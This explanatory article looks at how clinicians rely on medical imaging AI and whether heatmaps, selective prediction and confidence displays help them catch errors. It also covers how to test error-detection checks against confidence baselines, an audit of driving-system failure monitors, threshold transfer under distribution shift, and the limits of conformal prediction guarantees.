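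Jabbour's explanation for why the clinicians didn't notice is that a map only helps if they understand what it means. A highlighted bone is a poor way to show that a prediction depends on the patient's age. The clinician would have to work out the connection and then trust it enough to overrule the model.

Specialists also over-rely on models in this way. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Among inexperienced readers, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was right to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave readers a reason to trust the rest.

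Software could instead hide doubtful predictions, so that people don't have to spot the errors. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this on 259 clinicians treating patients with the same three conditions. Some saw all the predictions, and others saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The table covers only decisions where the software would withhold its prediction.

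| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions stopped clinicians from giving extra unneeded treatments, but they still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have taken a hidden prediction to mean that the disease was absent, even though they had ticked a box stating that it did not mean this. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before had less of this problem, but they were also older and more often physicians, so experience with AI may not be the reason.

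The software used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and only about 11% of those were correct. Even a good detector can therefore fail to restore a clinician's unaided performance if the interface changes how the clinician thinks about the case.

### Newer comparisons of confidence and explanations

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of display with 94 radiographers and students, who looked for fractures and other problems in arm and hand X-rays. Participants first judged the image alone, then saw a heatmap, and later saw the AI's diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong. Because everyone saw the heatmap first, the study can't cleanly separate the effects of the two displays. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations,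 so its stated confidence may have been a poor guide.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) tested several interface designs for high-stakes decisions and found that showing the AI's confidence helped people rely on the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Visual explanations produced a small improvement that was not statistically significant. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations raised participants' confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on the study's scale but did not make them more accurate than seeing the AI's prediction alone.

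Some results are more encouraging. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* tested readers who diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. After a wrong AI prediction, readers' confidence fell by an average of 0.154 with an explanation and 0.056 without one. After a correct prediction, it rose by 0.409 with an explanation and 0.296 without one. A useful explanation should produce this pattern, but the standard errors were large. Interviews in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of judging how far a cancer has spread, suggest that the type of explanation matters. One type let readers verify individual lesions and so catch local errors, but it didn't help them check the reasoning behind the overall stage.

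Explanations can improve people's average performance without helping them catch errors. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* found that annotated X-rays helped doctors who weren't specialists in the task, but all the advice in that study was correct, so annotations that only made doctors more likely to follow advice would have produced the same result.

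Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies with clinicians and called the evidence methodologically fragile. Heatmaps more often improved clinicians' opinions of the system, while their effect on decisions was less clear. Explanations based on examples or concepts had better results in several studies, which fits the ImageNet experiment but not the one with dogs.

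### Auditing a model is an easier task

The best case for heatmaps is that they can help developers find a shortcut that recurs across many images. Suppose a heatmap method highlights the ruler in 60% of skin photographs when a network relies on rulers, and in 30% when it doesn't. One highlighted ruler is weak evidence, but over 100 photographs a developer would expect about 60 highlighted rulers if the network relies on them and 30 if it doesn't. A developer who concluded that the network relies on rulers whenever more than 45 were highlighted would be wrong well under 1% of the time. This assumes that the method's mistakes vary from image to image. More photographs won't help if the method highlights rulers merely because they have sharp edges.

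A developer can then test the suspicion, for example by painting over the rulers as Anthony and Kamnitsas did. The heatmap only needs to give the developer something to test. Checking a false lead takes some time, but a real discovery can help the developer improve the training data and prevent many future errors.

A clinician with one patient has none of these advantages. The clinician has one heatmap, usually can't run an experiment, and must make a decision about this mole. Even knowing for certain that the network uses a shortcut may not help. If doctors mostly photograph suspicious moles with a ruler, a network that calls every mole with a ruler a melanoma might be right in 90 cases out of 100. A perfectly faithful heatmap would highlight the ruler in all 100. The developer would learn that the network is unsafe to use elsewhere, but the clinician couldn't tell the 10 wrong diagnoses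 from the 90 right ones. Rejecting all 100 would be reasonable if the goal is to avoid unsound reasoning, but the clinician would then have to diagnose all of these patients without the network.

A heatmap may not show an obviously wrong region when a model relies on age or on a colour cast over the whole image. Comparing the model's predictions across age groups would expose reliance on age more directly. People may also ignore the maps. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment by Adebayo's group in which people using heatmaps to debug models relied heavily on the predicted labels instead.

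## How should a check be tested before it is relied on?

A check's own AUROC can't show whether it finds errors that the model's confidence misses. Developers therefore have to measure how much error detection improves when they add the check to the confidence score.

### The nested comparison

Statisticians call this comparison nested, because the simpler detector uses part of the information that the fuller one uses. It has five steps:

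1. Define the failure that the check should detect.
2. Choose a simple confidence baseline, such as MSP or the margin.
3. Take labelled data that the model did not train on. Fit one detector to the baseline alone and another to the baseline plus the check.
4. Compare the two detectors on separate labelled data.
5. Repeat the comparison at each site, or under each kind of shift, where people will use the model.

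The result of testing a check can depend on how failure is defined. In the X-ray study, heatmap enrichment was nearly useless for finding false positives but did contain information about missed findings. A developer who wants to catch correct answers based on unsound reasoning needs different labels, such as a record of which diagnoses change when someone paints over the ruler.

Step 3 requires enough errors to learn from. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) fitted similar regressions to language models' confidence scores, and kept only datasets with at least 10 cases of the rarer outcome for each input to the regression. By that rule, a detector with three inputs (say the margin, augmentation agreement and enrichment) needs at least 30 errors, though measuring a small gain precisely takes many more. A model that is wrong 5% of the time makes 30 errors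 in about 600 predictions, and one that is wrong 1% of the time takes about 3,000.

No patient should appear in the data for both step 3 and step 4, which is why Chapagai and colleagues split the NIH test set by patient. They also compared the two detectors on the same 1,000 random resamples of patients. A resample with many hard cases lowers both detectors' scores, so luck has less effect on the difference between them.

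It helps to decide before testing how large a gain would be worth having, because in a large enough test even a gain of 0.001 in AUROC can be statistically significant. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) decided in advance that a training method would count as an improvement only if it raised AUROC by at least 0.02 and the confidence interval for the gain excluded zero.

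Picking the best check after scoring several makes it look better than it is. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* compared confidence signals on 18 pairs of model and benchmark. Plain maximum probability was best on 10 pairs, a combination of signals that included the paper's measure of image sensitivity was best on 7, and that measure alone was best on 1. But the best signal for each pair was picked from a large set after all of them had been scored, so some of the eight wins involving image sensitivity may be luck.

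In step 5, the developer should first test the detectors without refitting them, because a finished product would run that way at a new site. Refitting them with local labels is a separate test of whether the check could help a site that can supply labels.

### An audit of driving monitors

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) ran this kind of comparison on two driving systems in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*. A latent-space monitor predicts failures from a network's internal features, on the theory that these contain signs of difficulty missing from the output.

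LaneSegNet draws a map of nearby lanes from seven cameras, and VAD plans a car's path for the next three seconds. For LaneSegNet, the baseline monitor used only the lanes the system drew and its confidence in them. For VAD, it used the planned path, the car's own state and the driving command (such as "turn left"). These came to 24 numbers, compared with 512 internal features. The table gives AUROCs for predicting several kinds of failure.

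| System and failure | Internal features | Baseline | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet: lanes misplaced by more than 0.5 m on average | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| VAD: path more than 2 m from a human driver's, on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| VAD: final heading off by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| VAD: path touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The baseline did better in every row, and adding the internal features to it never gave a statistically clear improvement. Without that comparison, an AUROC of 0.868 would have looked like a success.

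A weaker baseline would have reversed the conclusion. For one definition of failure, which also counted collisions, the internal features scored 0.844. That was higher than a baseline using the car's state and command (0.753) or one using the planned path and command (0.815), but lower than one using the state, planned path and command together (0.900).

The second row is partly circular, because the planned path helps define the failure and is also one of the baseline's inputs. The last row avoids most of this problem, because its labels depend on a road map that the baseline doesn't have.

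The combined VAD monitor had 536 inputs, which made it easier to fit chance patterns in the training data, so the small drops in the last column don't show that internal features are harmful. For LaneSegNet, Advani and colleagues also tried combining the scores of two separately trained monitors. This raised AUROC by 0.007, with a confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.015. Combining the scores may help slightly, but the benefit would hardly matter in use. With the riskiest 20% of frames rejected, it lowered the failure rate among the rest from 32.86% to 32.78%. The VAD results also come from recordings, in which the car never acted on VAD's plans.

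### Controls that expose false success

A check can improve error detection without using the evidence it is meant to use. One way to test for this is to compare it with a baseline that ignores the image. In captioning, the position of a word in the caption rivalled several grounding scores. In the driving audit, the command alone predicted heading errors with an AUROC of 0.795, because these errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On strongly curved paths, every monitor was close to chance. The high AUROCs for heading therefore mostly show that the monitors distinguished turns from straight roads.

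Computing results separately for each class or finding reveals the same problem in classifiers, as it did for enrichment in Hanoi. A developer who has too few errors per class to do this can shuffle the check's scores among images with the same predicted class and then refit the fuller detector. The shuffled scores still differ between classes but contain no information about the individual image, so any gain that remains comes from knowing the predicted class.

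The comparison should also account for how much computing each check needs. Suppose a camera records 25 frames per second, or one every 40 milliseconds, and the network takes 10 milliseconds per frame. One pass fits in that time. The consistency score that Kalita and Singh tested needs seven passes, which take 70 milliseconds if they run one after another. If the developer can run seven passes, the consistency score should be compared with the best confidence score from seven passes, such as the average over altered copies, which did better in Kalita and Singh's tests.

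### How many warnings are right?

Sensitivity is the share of errors that a check flags, and specificity is the share of correct predictions that it leaves alone. Neither shows how often a warning is right, because that also depends on how common errors are. Here is a check with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, applied to 10,000 predictions:

| Errors among the 10,000 | Errors flagged | Correct predictions flagged | Share of flags that are errors |
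|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
| 500 | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| 100 | 80 | 990 | 7% |

If r is the error rate, s the sensitivity and t the specificity, the share in the last column is

s × r / [s × r + (1 − t) × (1 − r)]

The check would have the same AUROC in all three rows, but a reviewer has to examine about 3.4 flags to find one error when 500 predictions are wrong, and about 13 when 100 are wrong. To bring the share of flags that are errors back to 30% in the last row, the check would need a specificity of about 98%.

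Many studies test a check on equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, as in the first row. This is a reasonable way to measure AUROC, but the share of warnings that are correct in such a test doesn't apply to a model that is usually right.

A high share of correct warnings can also mislead unless one compares it with the error rate among all the predictions. More than half of the DenseNet's flags in Hanoi were false, so a check that warned about flags at random would have been right more than half the time.

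### Why rankings can transfer when thresholds don't

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same when a shift in their values changes which cases pass a threshold. Suppose three patients with edema (fluid in the lungs) have logits of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.4, and three without it have logits of 0.8, −0.5 and −1.0. With a threshold of 1.0, the network detects two of the three cases. If a new scanner lowers every logit by 1.5, AUROC is still 8/9 because the order is unchanged, but the network detects none of the cases.

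When Chapagai and colleagues moved the DenseNet from the NIH X-rays to Stanford's CheXpert dataset, its sensitivity to edema fell from 0.424 to 0.008. It detected about 1 of 121 cases, yet its AUROC for edema was 0.83. Its sensitivity to an enlarged heart fell from 0.409 to 0.136, although its AUROC for that condition was also above 0.82. Sensitivity sometimes rose. The transformer detected 49.5% of cases of atelectasis (partial lung collapse) at NIH and 70.0% at Stanford.

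A cut-off for error detection can also miss its target on new data. *Beyond Agreement* (2026) describes a system that scores terms extracted from biomedical texts. On datasets not used in training, its AUROC was about 0.85, compared with 0.791 for a count of how many models agreed. But with thresholds chosen to make 95% of the accepted terms correct, only 90% to 91% were correct, hardly better than the 89% for the count.

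The first use of local labels should be to check whether the ranking still holds and to reset the thresholds. In *CalibCause* (2026), a study of grading diabetic eye disease, agreement with the graders fell from 0.746 to 0.524 on a dataset left out of training (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Refitting the four cut-points between grades on 200 labelled images raised it to 0.597, recovering about a third of the loss. The same refitting added only 0.011 when the model had trained on images from that dataset, so most of the gain came from adapting the cut-points to the new data.

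New thresholds help less when the network has become worse at ranking images. Rahman and colleagues trained five kinds of network to detect glaucoma and tested them on photographs from other datasets, where average AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.702. They then chose new thresholds using 10% of the new images (between 48 and 70 photographs), but the average of sensitivity and specificity rose only from 0.616 to 0.639. In such cases, the labels would be better used for retraining the network or deciding not to use it.

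A hospital can sometimes improve a classifier's threshold without labelled data. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) used unlabelled images from a new setting to adjust the threshold of a children's pneumonia classifier to match the expected share of pneumonia cases. The average of sensitivity and specificity rose from 0.787 to 0.863, close to the 0.870 achieved with the best possible threshold. This method requires a good estimate of how common the disease is.

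When a finding is rare, even setting a threshold requires a large sample. Only 2.2% of the NIH test X-rays showed edema, so a random sample of 200 would contain about four cases. A hospital with so few cases is unlikely to also learn how a heatmap score relates to errors.

### What a conformal guarantee means

Conformal prediction replaces a single predicted class with a set of classes, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The developer chooses an acceptable miss rate, α, such as 10%. With 99 labelled calibration images, the method works as follows:

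1. For each image, compute one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct class.
2. Sort these 99 numbers and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new image, include every class whose probability is at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.

If the probabilities for a new image are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the set contains the first two classes. The software could accept a prediction when its set contains one class and send all other predictions to a person.

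The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new image is statistically interchangeable with the calibration images. The new image's number is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it falls within the first 90 at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated, though the sets may then be too large to be useful.

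The 90% coverage is an average over all images. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that it doesn't imply the same coverage for each subgroup. For example, if 900 patients have a common condition and 100 have a rare one, 95% coverage for the first group and 45% for the second still averages 90%.

The guarantee also doesn't limit the error rate among the predictions that the software accepts. Suppose the software accepts predictions for the 500 of 1,000 images whose sets contain one class, and 80 of those predictions are wrong. If 20 of the larger sets omit the right class, total coverage is 90%, but 16% of the accepted predictions are wrong. A developer who wants to limit that rate has to calibrate for it directly.

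A distribution shift breaks exchangeability, so conformal prediction can fall far short of its target coverage. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested conformal prediction for kidney disease on a new patient population. The prediction sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time, but did so only 22% to 25% of the time. For two of the models, at least 99% of the sets contained a single answer, so the output looked decisive even though about three-quarters of the answers were wrong. The paper recommends tracking coverage to detect shift, but this requires the correct diagnoses, so the warning may come late.

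Coverage can fall by no more than the size of the shift. Let ρ be the largest amount by which any event's probability differs between the old and new conditions. A miss is one such event, so its probability can rise by at most ρ. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves a result of this form for a different problem, where the guaranteed coverage falls from 1 − α to 1 − α − ρ. If α is 0.10 and ρ is 0.05, coverage is still at least 85%. For the kidney models, a fall from 90% to 25% implies a ρ of roughly 0.65 or more. Nobody knows ρ in advance for images from a new hospital.

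Software that detects a shift doesn't solve this problem. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), standard detectors found a shift in all eight supply-chain tasks, but their scores had a correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss of coverage. A much better guide was the model's reliance on its most important feature, measured by SHAP, which had a correlation of 0.85 across 16 tasks. Explanations used this way help judge a whole model before deployment, but they don't identify which predictions are wrong.

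The most direct remedy is to recalibrate with local cases. *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026) tested this on software that outlines 12 organs on CT scans. Some thresholds meet a guarantee only by flagging almost everything, which makes them useless. With 25 labelled scans from the new site, one method of calculating a high-probability guarantee avoided such thresholds for six organs, and a looser method avoided them for two. The paper therefore recommends that any such test report the number of calibration cases, the useless thresholds and the resulting false positives.
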